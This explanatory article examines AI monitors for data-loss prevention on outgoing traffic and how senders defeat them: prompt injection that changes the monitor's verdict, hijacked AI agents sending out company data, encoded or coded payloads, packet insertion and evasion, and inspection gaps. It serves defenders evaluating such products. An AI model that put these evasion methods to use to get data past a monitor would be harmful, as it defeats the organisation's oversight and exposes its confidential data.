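# Prompt injection and hidden payloads against AI monitors of outgoing network traffic

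## What an AI traffic monitor does and how it can be defeated

Data-loss prevention (DLP) is the branch of computer security that tries to keep confidential or regulated data, such as card numbers, patient records, source code or the terms of an unannounced merger, inside an organisation. Organisations place DLP controls wherever data can leave, including on mail servers, on laptops, in cloud storage, and on the path between their network and the internet. In the last few years several security vendors have introduced AI monitors, which put a language model on that network path. The model reads outgoing traffic, meaning everything the organisation's devices and servers send to outside systems, and returns a verdict on each piece, such as allow, block or send for review.

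A sender can defeat an AI monitor with prompt injection or payload smuggling. Prompt injection is text written to change the model's verdict. Payload smuggling puts the data in a form that the monitor does not recognise but the recipient can restore.

### DLP before language models

The simplest method is pattern matching. A rule looks for sixteen digits arranged like a card number, or for a listed keyword such as a project's codename. Microsoft, whose Purview suite includes DLP, recommends patterns for data with a standard format and offers other methods for the rest. Exact data match compares traffic with a hashed (scrambled but still comparable) copy of a real table, such as a company's customer account numbers, so an unrelated number of the right length doesn't raise an alarm. Trainable classifiers learn from sample documents and suit contracts and other texts without a fixed layout.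 Document fingerprinting recognises a company's standard forms.

To make a fingerprint, an administrator uploads a blank form, such as a patent template. Purview stores a hash of its word pattern and later flags outgoing documents built on the same form. The administrator can require 30% to 90% of the text to match, or require an exact match, which any small change to the text will defeat. Microsoft says the method misses password-protected files, files that contain only images, files over 4 MB, and documents that lack some of the form's original text. A fingerprint therefore protects the form more than the secret written into it, and it won't detect an ordinary email in which an inventor describes the same invention without using the template.

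Some DLP systems examine the size, timing, source and destination of a transfer rather than its content. *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022), a survey, found that content-based systems are more common. It also repeated common criticisms of them, that regular expressions (formulas that define patterns) offer limited protection and raise many false alarms, and that traditional fingerprints fail to recognize data that someone has altered.

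### Why vendors added language models

The vendor dope.security launched its model-based product in September 2025 with fewer false alarms as the main selling point. SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed the company's argument that older data loss prevention (DLP) tools flag so much harmless traffic that customers switch them off or leave them in a mode that only records. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but PayPal's engineers, who run such a system and do not sell it, describe a similar difficulty. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that carries millions of PayPal's requests to language models each day. The engineers observe that whether a given date or number is sensitive depends on the sentence around it. Where a use case calls for DLP, their gateway combines pattern rules with an internally hosted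 detection model that takes the surrounding words into account. They say this reduces exposure but does not guarantee that nothing sensitive gets out.

Patterns also miss secrets that have no recognisable format. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of secrets left in the source files of scientific preprints, gives the example of a comment that states a username and password in an ordinary English sentence. A rule can't catch that password, but a model that can follow the sentence has a fair chance of catching it.

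The extent of this advantage is less clear. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) reports that language models outperform rules and older machine learning at finding personal data, but struggle with data that is sensitive only in certain contexts unless they are given the background. A supplier's name may be public knowledge at one firm and a trade secret at another, and a monitor cannot tell which from the upload alone. Sources also disagree about false alarms. dope.security's *ChatGPT DLP* promises a sharp reduction but gives no figure, whereas *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) lists higher false positives among the drawbacks of models that judge meaning. Buyers should measure any reduction on their own traffic.

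### One upload, step by step

Suppose an employee attaches a customer spreadsheet to a ChatGPT prompt on a laptop that runs dope.security's product, Dopamine DLP. A proxy on the laptop, which is software that all web traffic passes through, detects the upload and extracts the text from the prompt and the file. The text goes to dope.security's cloud service, which passes it to an OpenAI model for classification and returns "Sensitive" or "Not Sensitive" within a second or two. The proxy then applies the administrator's policy, stopping the upload in Block mode or letting it through and logging it in Monitor mode. According to dope.security's *Rip & replace legacy DLP*, the system records the user, the action, the category of data and a short explanation of why the model flagged it.

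According to the product manual, dope.security's *Dopamine DLP*, the model looks for four categories of data: intellectual property, payment card data, health information and personal information. Administrators can list trusted destinations, and uploads to these skip inspection and produce no DLP violation. In both modes, the employee sees a notice when the system finds sensitive data, so a dishonest employee can learn whether an upload was detected.

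The company stresses in its marketing that inspection happens "on the device", and *ChatGPT DLP* even describes the prompt as "classified locally", but the steps on the same page contradict this. dope.security's *Claude DLP* is more exact, explaining that the device applies the policy while the extracted text goes out for classification. To keep customer data away from ChatGPT, the product therefore sends that data to OpenAI, under terms that forbid OpenAI to retain it. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), which presents a rival system that runs on the customer's own hardware, calls this arrangement a "data exposure paradox". The no-retention terms will be good enough for many companies, but not for one whose contracts forbid third-party processing.

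### Other designs

Cloudflare inspects traffic on its own network instead of on the laptop. According to Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025), the service first identifies the application and what the user is doing there, such as sending a prompt in ChatGPT. It then uses its knowledge of that application's format to find the prompt inside the request, and passes the prompt to several models. Presidio finds personal data, Promptguard2 looks for malicious prompts, and Llama3-70B, a general-purpose model, covers a wide range of topics. Cloudflare hosts these open-source models itself, so it does not send prompts to another vendor.

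Customers can also describe a prohibited topic in plain language. Cloudflare's *Define custom topics for AI prompt protection* gives the example of a confidential merger. A description of the deal discussions catches a prompt that paraphrases them, even if it never uses the word "merger" or names the companies. A keyword list would miss such a prompt. For literal values such as internal codenames, Cloudflare still tells customers to use a wordlist or a pattern.

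A language model can also monitor traffic without written instructions. *How Cato Uses Large Language Models to Improve Data Loss Prevention* (Fried, 2024) describes a system that turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for documents with similar meaning. The system holds labelled examples of documents such as tax forms and medical records. An example *y* counts as a neighbour of a new document *x* if 1 − similarity(*x*, *y*) ≤ *R*, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and *R* is a fixed radius. The system gives *x* the majority label among its neighbours. This design has no instructions for a sender to override, but the sender can still shift a document's embedding by changing its text.

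Microsoft sells two network-layer products that are easy to confuse. One, Prompt Injection Protection (formerly Prompt Shield), reads prompts on their way to a chatbot and blocks those that look like attacks on it. Microsoft's *Configure Prompt Shield for AI Traffic Inspection* presents it as a defence for the chatbot's model; it does not search for confidential data. According to *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026), the product depends on TLS inspection, in which the organisation decrypts web traffic at a point it controls, reads it, and encrypts it again. Microsoft says that for applications without built-in support, an administrator has to enter the web address and the prompt's exact location in the request.

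Microsoft's other product, Purview network data security, does search for confidential data. *Extend Purview data security to the network layer via Entra GSA integration* (2026) announced inspection of text, prompts and files in network traffic, with general release planned for late September to late October 2026. The detection rules can be quite traditional. An example policy for a finance department in Microsoft's *Use Network Data Security to help prevent sharing sensitive information* blocks bank account numbers, card numbers, social security numbers and anything labelled "Confidential". An unlabelled paragraph summarising next quarter's results would meet none of those conditions. According to the same guide, which was written for the preview, Microsoft's own network service covers only files, so a buyer who needs typed prompts covered should test that before relying on the announcement.

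### Instructions and traffic in one stream

In a monitor that works from written instructions, a program prepares the text for each verdict by putting the operator's instructions, such as a request to decide whether what follows contains customer data, before the text extracted from the traffic. The model processes the combined text as a single sequence, and its prediction of what comes next is the verdict.

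Nothing in this process marks the instructions as binding and the traffic as only evidence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with an older one in databases. Attackers used to slip commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also attributes the problem to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

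Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the data a model reads, so that the model acts on the text instead of only assessing it. The text doesn't have to look like a command. Cloudflare concedes that Llama3-70B could misclassify a prompt containing a customer's home address if the address is followed by a remark that it is not personal information.

NIST separates direct from indirect injection by the attacker's position. In direct injection, the attacker is the model's main user and types the text in. In indirect injection, the attacker controls something the model will read later, such as a web page or a document. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adds that the user then becomes the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. An AI monitor is in the same position as the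 recruiter's model. Its user is the security team, and the sender of the traffic has no access to its instructions but writes the material it reads. Injection against a monitor is therefore indirect, even when an employee types every word.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), text planted in security logs changed a model's verdict on those logs, and *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) reports the same weakness in current models that classify text. Neither paper tested a DLP product, but reaching a DLP verdict is the same kind of task.

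### Misjudged data and unrecognised data

In a successful prompt injection, the monitor allows the card numbers through even though they are in plain view, because planted instructions have changed its verdict. Payload smuggling hides the data instead, so it can succeed even when the model may be working perfectly. The sender encodes the data, turns it into an image, rewords it or spreads it over several requests. The two attacks need largely different defenses. A model that ignores every planted instruction will still pass a file it cannot decode, and decoding every file does not prevent a sentence in one of them from changing the verdict.

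Simple filters are weak against smuggling. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which covers the theft of AI models through chatbot replies, notes that senders can easily evade pattern filters by re-encoding the data. Rewording and jargon also evade rule-based data loss prevention (DLP), according to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse*. A language model has an advantage against rewording because it can recognise a paraphrase.

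That advantage disappears if the sender and recipient have agreed on a code in advance. Suppose a remark about the weather means that a merger will go ahead. The message contains only that remark, and the agreement that gives it meaning never crosses the network, so even a flawless model would allow the message. Such a code carries little information per message, though. Choosing one of 1,024 agreed phrases conveys 10 bits, the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. That is enough to report the merger decision, but sending a customer database would take a huge number of messages or a much denser and more conspicuous code.

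### Four senders

Most prohibited transfers probably come from careless employees. In March 2023, Samsung staff pasted semiconductor source code into ChatGPT, and the company responded by banning such tools. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler counted over 410 million DLP violations involving ChatGPT in 2025, typically by people who only wanted to work faster. Careless employees know little about the monitor and don't try to mislead it. They usually send the data in its original form, and they have no accomplice waiting to decode it. They are the easiest senders to catch, and vendors' examples mostly describe them.

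A deliberate insider knows which data is valuable, often knows which monitoring product the company uses, and controls the wording, format, timing and destination of what is sent. The insider can also agree on a code with the recipient in person. If the product shows users its verdicts, as dope.security's does, the insider can try different versions until no notice appears. David C observes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks this way, which makes failed attempts worth logging.

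Malware is a program that acts on behalf of someone outside the company. It may contain no information about the company's policies, but it controls every byte it sends. The people who wrote it usually also wrote the software that receives the data, so they can easily build a shared code into both, and the malware doesn't have to send readable text. It also doesn't have to use the services that a monitor was built around. Dopamine DLP supports a named set of applications, including ChatGPT, Dropbox and Google Drive, and malware can send its data somewhere else.

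The newest sender is an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email and a web browser on someone's behalf. An attacker plants instructions in a page or message that the agent will read, and the agent uses the access its user gave it to send company data out. Brodt and colleagues include this kind of data theft in their review of 36 studies and incidents. The agent isn't planning to deceive anyone. The attacker, who may know nothing about the monitor, chooses the destination and can specify how the agent should disguise the data. The planted text can therefore include the agreed code, along with a second injection aimed at whatever monitor reads the outgoing request. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), monitoring on the laptop can't reach agents that run in virtual machines or entirely in the cloud.

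### A company with a million requests a day

Error rates mean little without a traffic volume. Suppose a company sends 1,000,000 outgoing requests a day, 100 of which carry prohibited data. A request here is one call from a device or browser to a website or another outside system, not counting the reply. This is close to the unit Microsoft uses to bill for network inspection. The volume is ordinary, since *Data Loss Prevention* (Liu and Kuhn, 2010) already described millions of emails a day at a typical enterprise.

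The rate of one prohibited request in 10,000 is an assumption, but a plausible one. Zscaler's 410 million violations came from 989.3 billion AI transactions analysed in one year, or about four in 10,000. Those violations were alerts, not confirmed leaks, and involved only ChatGPT. Traffic to AI tools is also likely to contain sensitive text more often than traffic in general. When prohibited requests are this rare, even a small error rate on the 999,900 harmless requests will produce more false alarms than there are leaks to find.

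Some prohibited transfers also matter more than others. If 99 out of 100 are careless pastes and one is an insider sending out the customer database, a monitor can catch 99% of them and still miss the one that could ruin the company.

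## Getting the traffic into readable form

A language model takes text, but outgoing traffic consists mostly of encrypted packets. Before a model can judge any of the example company's million daily requests, ordinary software has to select the request, decrypt it, put its packets in order, find the message, extract text from any attached file and cut that text to a length the model accepts. Every step can lose data, and the loss is easy to overlook. A model that receives empty or partial text will usually find nothing wrong, and the log then shows an ordinary allowed request.

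### Choosing what to inspect

Products differ widely in which traffic they inspect. Cloudflare's DLP covers web traffic but not other protocols such as email, and it skips anything an administrator has put under a Do Not Inspect rule. Check Point's *Data Loss Prevention* describes a narrower product, which covers files moving through a browser but does not support native applications (programs installed on the computer). An employee who uploads a file with a storage service's desktop program instead of its website avoids inspection, probably without knowing it. Cloudflare's custom prompt topics, which can catch a paraphrased mention of a merger, work only in ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude.

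dope.security's *Meet Dopamine DLP, Endpoint Data Loss Prevention Powered by AI* explains that the laptop proxy automatically excludes the company's approved cloud applications. This avoids alarms about normal business, but an insider could save a customer list to approved storage and share it with an outsider from there.

Lists of destinations also become outdated. Fortinet's *Protecting GenAI Access using DLP*, a set-up guide for the company's firewalls, lists ChatGPT under chat.openai.com, but OpenAI moved the service to chatgpt.com in 2024. A firewall rule that includes only the old address would not apply DLP to traffic sent to the new one.

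Traffic that no one selected for inspection isn't scanned, so it leaves no DLP record. To find it, a security team has to compare the DLP log with a fuller one, such as the firewall's list of connections. The designer can then inspect traffic to those destinations, let it through uninspected, or block it. Fortinet recommends blocking AI applications entirely where a company needs stronger protection than scanning gives.

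### TLS inspection

A browser normally encrypts a request so that only the destination can read it, and checks the destination's identity by its certificate, a small signed file. TLS inspection replaces this connection with two encrypted ones, from the browser to a proxy and from the proxy to the destination. In Microsoft's version, the proxy creates a certificate for each site as needed and signs it under the company's own certificate authority. Browsers accept the certificate because the company has installed that authority's root certificate on its devices. The proxy decrypts the request before forwarding it, so it can scan the contents with data loss prevention (DLP) tools.

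Some applications, including many mobile apps, use certificate pinning, which means they accept only certificates their developer chose in advance. A pinned app refuses the proxy's certificate and stops working, so vendors exempt these apps from decryption. Microsoft's automatic bypass list includes Dropbox, iCloud, DocuSign and Microsoft Graph. People use Dropbox and iCloud to store and share files, so the list exempts some of the most likely destinations for a leak. Versa Networks' *Certificate Pinning* describes a similar list and adds that filters based on web addresses still work on the exempted traffic, so a company can still block a storage service even if it can't read the uploads.

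Newer web protocols cause further gaps. Microsoft's TLS inspection does not negotiate HTTP/2. Most sites fall back to the older HTTP/1.1, but a site that requires HTTP/2 won't load until an administrator exempts it from inspection. The setup in Fortinet's guide blocks QUIC, the transport protocol underneath HTTP/3, and Müller (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Global Secure Access*, disables it in a walk-through of Microsoft's service. According to Aryaka's *Are Current Inline DLP Solutions Falling Short for GenAI/LLM Transactions?*, some DLP products let HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 traffic through without security checks. Aryaka sells a competing service and does not name the products, but a buyer can easily test whether a product does this.

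Losses at this stage are easier to trace than most. Microsoft's traffic log marks each connection as Bypassed or Intercepted, records whether inspection succeeded, and names the policy that applied. Sorting the bypassed connections by destination and volume shows how much traffic the company isn't reading and where it goes.

### Reassembling the message

A network carries a request as numbered packets, which can arrive out of order, more than once or not at all. The recipient's computer uses the numbers to rebuild the message, and a monitor has to rebuild the same message. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that a monitor that only watches copies of the packets cannot reliably do this. They studied intrusion detection systems, which search network traffic for attacks, and described two ways for an attacker to exploit differences between the monitor's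 version of a message and the recipient's.

In insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the recipient rejects. Suppose a rule searches for the word MERGER. If the monitor accepts a stray packet containing an X, it reads MERXGER and finds no match, while the recipient discards the X and reads MERGER. In evasion, the monitor rejects a packet that the recipient accepts. It might drop the packet with the G and read MERER. Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but makes evasion easier, because it will reject more packets that some recipients would accept.

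A monitor is safe from insertion and evasion only if it handles packets the same way as the recipient, and recipients differ. When two fragments overlapped and disagreed, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux kept the newer data in some cases. Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular commercial products and found all of them vulnerable to both attacks.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, traced the problem to three causes. The monitor may analyse the protocol incompletely, lack information about how the recipient's software treats unclear cases, or lack information about whether a packet will reach the recipient. Better programming can fix the incomplete analysis, but the traffic doesn't contain the missing information. A monitor could try every possible reading, but the number of readings grows too fast. In one of their examples, eight packets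 contain two candidates for each of four letters, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible words, including "root" and "nice". Twenty such letters would give more than a million.

They proposed a traffic normaliser, a device in the traffic's path that rewrites packets so that they can be read only one way. For instance, if two copies of the same data conflict, it can replace the later copy with the earlier one, so that the monitor and the recipient get the same version. They identified more than 70 such corrections. A normaliser has to hold packets in memory, which slows traffic down, and some corrections break legitimate uses. For example, raising a packet's hop limit ensures it reaches the recipient but disables traceroute, a common diagnostic tool.

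Their normaliser stood between the internet and the monitor to clean incoming traffic, so outgoing packets would reach the monitor first, with their ambiguities intact. For sites worried about outgoing attacks, Handley and colleagues suggested a normaliser on each side of the monitor, or a monitor built into the normaliser. A TLS inspection proxy comes close to the built-in design. It ends the sender's connection, rebuilds the data and sends it on over a new connection, so the destination receives only packets that the proxy made. This removes most ambiguity about the packets, but the meaning of the data in them can still be ambiguous. Handley and colleagues also conceded that little can be done if the computers at both ends are compromised and use an encrypted or covert channel. Malware that sends data to its author's own server is a similar case, because the attacker controls both ends.

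A monitor can have every packet in order and still fail to reassemble a message that was sent in parts. Many AI applications use WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open instead of sending separate requests. Aryaka reports that one unit of data can span several WebSocket messages, and that some DLP products stop inspecting a connection once they encounter WebSocket data. File uploads can have the same problem. According to an older copy of Cloudflare's documentation, Google Drive breaks large uploads into requests of up to 280 MB, and Cloudflare's DLP could not look inside a ZIP archive split this way. In March 2026 Cloudflare introduced a method that scans archives as they arrive and removes the limits on file size. A company that sends large archives should test whether the new method also joins split ones.

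Long connections have another weakness, which Handley and colleagues call the cold start problem. When a monitor restarts, it loses its record of connections already open, and a patient attacker can keep one open until that happens. A chat session that stays connected all day gives an attacker the same opportunity without any planning.

When a company's own chatbot streams its replies, the text leaves a few characters at a time, and no single piece contains a whole card number. Some services resend everything so far with each new piece, so one card number can raise several alarms. The usual remedy is to scan the complete reply before releasing it, as Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes for the company's AI Gateway. The user sees nothing until the scan finishes, and customers who find this too slow can scan requests only. The gateway also serves repeated replies from a cache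 without scanning them again, so a reply that passed an old policy can still go out after the policy changes, until the cached copy expires.

### Finding the message inside the request

A request to a chatbot contains much more than the prompt, including account details, settings and fields that only that application uses. To extract the prompt, the monitor's parser must match the request's format, which the application's developers can change without notice. In its guide, Fortinet describes chatbot sites as highly dynamic, recommends separate rules for messages and files, and warns that using both may still not be foolproof. Typed prompts to Gemini and DeepSeek appear in its sample logs as files of unknown type, and Fortinet instructs administrators to widen the file rule to include unknown types.

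Support for formats also varies. According to Microsoft's April 2026 guidance, Prompt Injection Protection supports only applications that send JSON, a text format with named fields, and excludes those that use URL encoding, such as Gemini. A DLP monitor with the same parser would have the same gap. Cisco Umbrella's *Supported File and Form Types* lists both formats, along with XML and multipart forms, which combine text and files in one request.

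Recognising the format does not guarantee that the monitor will read all of it. Cloudflare's AI Gateway scans the raw text of a request but doesn't decode images and attachments in base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. It does not follow links or inspect the binary parts of multipart forms either. An employee could ask for a summary of an attached customer list, and the gateway would scan the question and not the list. (Encoded data inside a correctly extracted prompt is a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

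The log of such a request will show an inspection with no findings. A designer can make the loss visible by storing, with every verdict, the size of the request and the length of the text that reached the model. For example, a 3 MB request that yielded 40 characters is worth checking again.

### Extracting text from files

The argument from intrusion detection applies again here, and normalising packets does not help. The model judges text an extractor has taken from a file, but the proxy forwards the file itself. The recipient opens the file in different software, which may show something else.

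A PDF, for example, can contain machine-readable text that differs from what appears on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical when displayed, but one contained a sixth problem that only text-extraction software would find. Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem when it was in the file, and Claude's answer sheet included a note that the problem was not on the printed page. Howard ran each combination once, so the experiment gives no failure rate, but it shows that invisible text can become part of what a model works on.

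In Ptacek and Newsham's terms, the sixth problem is an insertion, because the software reads text that a person looking at the page does not see. A sender could use such text to make a confidential page look harmless to a model. A scanned contract can cause the corresponding evasion, in which the software misses text that the recipient reads. The scan is a picture of a page, often with no machine-readable text, so a simple extractor returns nothing. Employees send files like this every day without meaning to hide anything.

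One remedy is to render each page as an image, read it with optical character recognition (OCR), and compare the result with the extracted text. This takes time, and many harmless files will fail the comparison because of poor scans or text added for screen readers. Handley and colleagues foresaw a similar difficulty with flagging suspicious packets, since networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic. A stricter remedy is to forward a new file built only from what the monitor read. This is normalisation in the original sense, and it has a similar drawback, because a flattened spreadsheet loses its formulas and a rebuilt contract loses its digital signature.

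Cisco Umbrella's OCR requires a resolution of at least 300 dots per inch and text of at least 10 points, and it supports only English. Screenshots are often closer to 100 dots per inch, so many would fall below the stated minimum resolution.

File size limits for inspection vary by a factor of thirty. Check Point inspects uploads up to 16 MB. Forcepoint's *File Size Limits* gives 40 MB or 10 MB, depending on the kind of detection pattern the customer uses. Cisco's *Supported File and Form Types*, for its Secure Access service, gives a limit of 50 MB for plain text and allows up to 100 embedded files nested ten levels deep. Palo Alto Networks' on-device software agent handles 300 MB and 50 levels of nesting. A database export can easily exceed most of these limits. They change often, so buyers should check them.

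How a scanner handles files above its size limit matters as much as the limit itself. As of February 2025, Skyhigh Security's *DLP File Processing* described a reduced scan for oversized files that checked the name, extension and size but not the content, so counting it as a full scan would overstate the coverage. The July 2026 edition gives the limit for web traffic as 50 MB, or 250 MB with an advanced licence, and also describes partial scans of large files. Check Point writes a "Skip" entry to the log for encrypted or oversized files. This is good practice, but its documentation describes the entry only for downloads, and leaks travel in uploads.

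Some products let administrators check extraction directly. Since August 2026, Cloudflare has offered a test scan that accepts a sample file and shows what DLP found in it, including the OCR output. The sample goes straight to the scanner, so the test can't detect data lost during decryption or reassembly.

### Cutting the text to fit the model

A model accepts a limited amount of text at once, and a vendor may set a lower limit to save time and money. Microsoft's Prompt Injection Protection cuts off prompts after 10,000 characters. If a DLP monitor did the same to a contract of 120,000 characters, the model would check only the first twelfth. The logged verdict would appear to cover the whole contract unless the designer also recorded the cut.

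The alternative is to split the text into overlapping pieces and judge each one. If *L* is the length of the text, *W* the length of a piece and *V* the overlap, the number of pieces is (*L* − *V*) / (*W* − *V*), rounded up. For the contract, with pieces of 10,000 characters and an overlap of 1,000, this is 119,000 / 9,000, or 14 pieces. Any passage of up to 1,000 characters will appear whole in at least one of them. The company pays for 14 verdicts instead of one, and each could be a false alarm. Splitting can also separate facts that are sensitive only together, such as a patient's name on page 2 and a diagnosis on page 30.

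### On the device or on the network

Handley and colleagues considered monitoring on the receiving computers as an alternative to normalisation. A monitor on the computer can observe how that computer handled each packet, but a company has to install and maintain it on every machine instead of watching a few network links. The advantage is smaller for outgoing traffic, because the company's laptop is the sender. Software on the laptop can find out exactly what the browser sent, but it is no better than a network proxy at predicting how the recipient will open a file. If it works as a local proxy, as dope.security's does, it also has to decrypt the traffic, and applications that use certificate pinning can reject its certificate too.

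A device agent works wherever the laptop goes and can cover transfers that don't use the network, such as copying files to a USB drive. But it only works on supported devices. Palo Alto Networks' agent, for example, runs on Windows and macOS but not on phones or Linux servers. A network proxy can cover those machines if their traffic passes through it and they trust its certificate.

The two designs overlap. Microsoft inspects traffic in its cloud, but Müller's walk-through also requires a Windows device registered with the company, Microsoft's client software and a root certificate on the device. Microsoft's *Known limitations for Global Secure Access* says that the Windows client does not support secure DNS, which protects the lookup of web addresses, so the secure DNS setting can affect whether the client captures the traffic. A company with both laptops and servers will probably need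 both designs and a record of which one covers each machine.

### How much of the traffic the model reads

The losses multiply, so the model judges *d* × *p* × *r* × *j* of all requests, where *d* is the share of requests the monitor decrypts, *p* the share of those it parses, *r* the share of those it reads in full and *j* the share of those that get a verdict from the model. The table applies this formula to the example company, with its 1,000,000 requests a day and 100 prohibited transfers. All the percentages are illustrative.

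| Stage | All requests: share that passes | Requests left | Prohibited transfers: share that passes | Transfers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | – | 1,000,000 | – | 100 |
| Decrypted | 85% | 850,000 | 70% | 70 |
| Parsed | 90% | 765,000 | 80% | 56 |
| Read in full | 95% | 726,750 | 70% | 39 |
| Judged by the model | 98% | 712,215 | 95% | 37 |

The model judges 71% of all requests but only 37% of the prohibited ones. The second figure is lower because leaks are assumed to be more likely than ordinary traffic to go to storage services on bypass lists and to travel in large files, archives and images. The 37% is slightly too low, since a model may find the confidential part of a file that it reads only in part. But it is far too high for an insider who has learned which route the monitor does not read, because that person can use the route every time.

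A company can fill in the first row from its TLS log and the others from the sizes and lengths stored with each verdict. The result may change what the company buys. If the model catches 99% of the prohibited transfers it judges, the whole monitor catches about 37 of the 100. A perfect model would catch less than one more per day. Raising the share of prohibited transfers read in full from 70% to 90% would catch about ten more per day.

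## Recognising sensitive data that has been encoded or reworded

A monitor can extract every character of a request and still fail to recognise the data in it. If an employee converts a customer list to Base64 before sending it, the model receives the whole list as a long run of letters and digits, which the recipient can quickly decode into names and addresses. Senders can change the form of data in many ways, and the monitor must undo each one differently.

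| Change of form | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding | A list in Base64 or hexadecimal | The matching decoder |
| Inserted or swapped characters | A card number with odd spacing | Rules for cleaning up the text |
| Nested encoding | Base64 text that decodes to more encoded text | Several decoders, in the right order |
| Paraphrase or translation | A merger described in other words | An understanding of the text, and knowledge of what is secret |
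| Message hidden in ordinary wording | A friendly email that contains a code | The rule that the sender and recipient use |
| Encryption | A file locked with a secret key | The key |

Encodings such as Base64 are publicly documented, so ordinary software can reverse them, even when they are nested, and can remove most inserted characters. Software can't restore the original wording from a paraphrase because the paraphrase discards it, but a reader who knows the sensitive information, such as details of a merger, can still recognise it. Recovering hidden messages or encrypted data requires a rule or key that only the sender and recipient have.

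### The DataSIR benchmark

*DataSIR* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well software recognises sensitive data after changes like these. It covers 26 categories of data chosen from major privacy and financial regulations, including passport numbers, email addresses and database connection strings. The researchers collected 131,890 samples and expanded the dataset to 1,647,501 by applying 21 transformations, including Base64, Morse code, reversed text, acrostic poems and inserted characters. Some transformations work only on digits and others only on Chinese characters, so between 8 and 14 apply to each category.

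DataSIR tested four older language tools (HanLP, spaCy, NLTK and Presidio) and four language models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). According to the paper's slides, the older tools identified the right category less than 5% of the time, and the language models more than 60%. The language models did better when the prompt included more background.

The gap is real, but existing DLP products are probably stronger than it suggests. The researchers set up NLTK to label parts of speech, and spaCy's standard English model has no category for passport numbers, so neither could have scored well even on unaltered data. A commercial product with patterns for each of the 26 categories would do better on the original data, though a pattern for card numbers still won't match a card number encoded in Base64.

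Gemini had the best results of the four models. The researchers scored it on naming the category and on restoring the data to its original form.

| Data given to Gemini | Named the right category | Restored the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.58% | 95.08% |
| All transformed data | 64.39% | 75.26% |
| URL encoding | 86.02% | 97.49% |
| Inserted special characters | 66.02% | 68.71% |
| Base64 | 59.02% | 66.47% |
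| Nested encoding | 57.68% | 60.21% |
| Hexadecimal | 16.00% | 0.00% |

Overall, Gemini scored 8 percentage points lower at naming the category and 20 points lower at restoring the data when the data had been transformed. The individual rows are harder to compare because each transformation applies to a different mix of categories. Scores are higher for URL-encoded data than for the original data, for example. URL encoding changes only Chinese characters and some symbols, so much of the text stays readable.

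The 0% for hexadecimal is also misleading. Only two categories in this dataset have a hexadecimal version, the numbers that identify a mobile phone and a SIM card. Mo and colleagues explain that Gemini could not tell these from MAC addresses, which identify network hardware and are normally written in hexadecimal. Binary and octal versions of the same two categories gave the opposite result, with 98% restored but only 18% named correctly. All the scores for these three number systems are multiples of 2%, which would fit a test of only 50 samples each.

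### Naming a category and stopping a leak

The share of leaks that Gemini would have stopped could be well above 64%. DataSIR counts it as an error if Gemini decodes a passport number but labels it a national identity number, even though a company that prohibits sending either would still block the transfer. Such mix-ups were common. Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the category) with recall (the share of the category that the model finds), was generally below 40% for passports, personal identity numbers, driver's licences and transaction amounts. It was above 90% for data with a distinctive format, such as email and IP addresses.

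DataSIR can't provide that share. It also can't provide a false positive rate, because every sample belongs to a sensitive category. A model that labelled everything sensitive would block every leak in the dataset, but in use it would also block all of a company's harmless traffic.

The samples also lack the surrounding text of a real message. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured how much this matters for a small model that OpenAI released to find personal data and passwords. The model found 31.8% of private phone numbers that appeared alone, 57.4% when a phrase after the number explained what it was, and 91.9% when the phrase came first. A careless employee who pastes a whole email thread includes many such phrases, but a deliberate insider can leave them out, so DataSIR better represents the insider.

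*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared types of personal-data detectors on noisy and informal text. Rule-based systems missed non-standard formats, whereas language models confused types of data and sometimes gave unstable output. The paper proposes combining the two approaches. In a DLP monitor that does this, a pattern or checksum can determine the data's type once the data is back in its normal form.

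### Results from newer models

DataSIR's models date from spring 2025, and decoding has improved since then. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave texts with encoded messages to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the kind of small, cheap models a monitor might use for a million requests a day. Each recovered at least 86 of 87 Base64 messages and 53 of 56 hexadecimal ones. However, the researchers told the models which encoding to expect, while a monitor would first have to notice the encoding itself.

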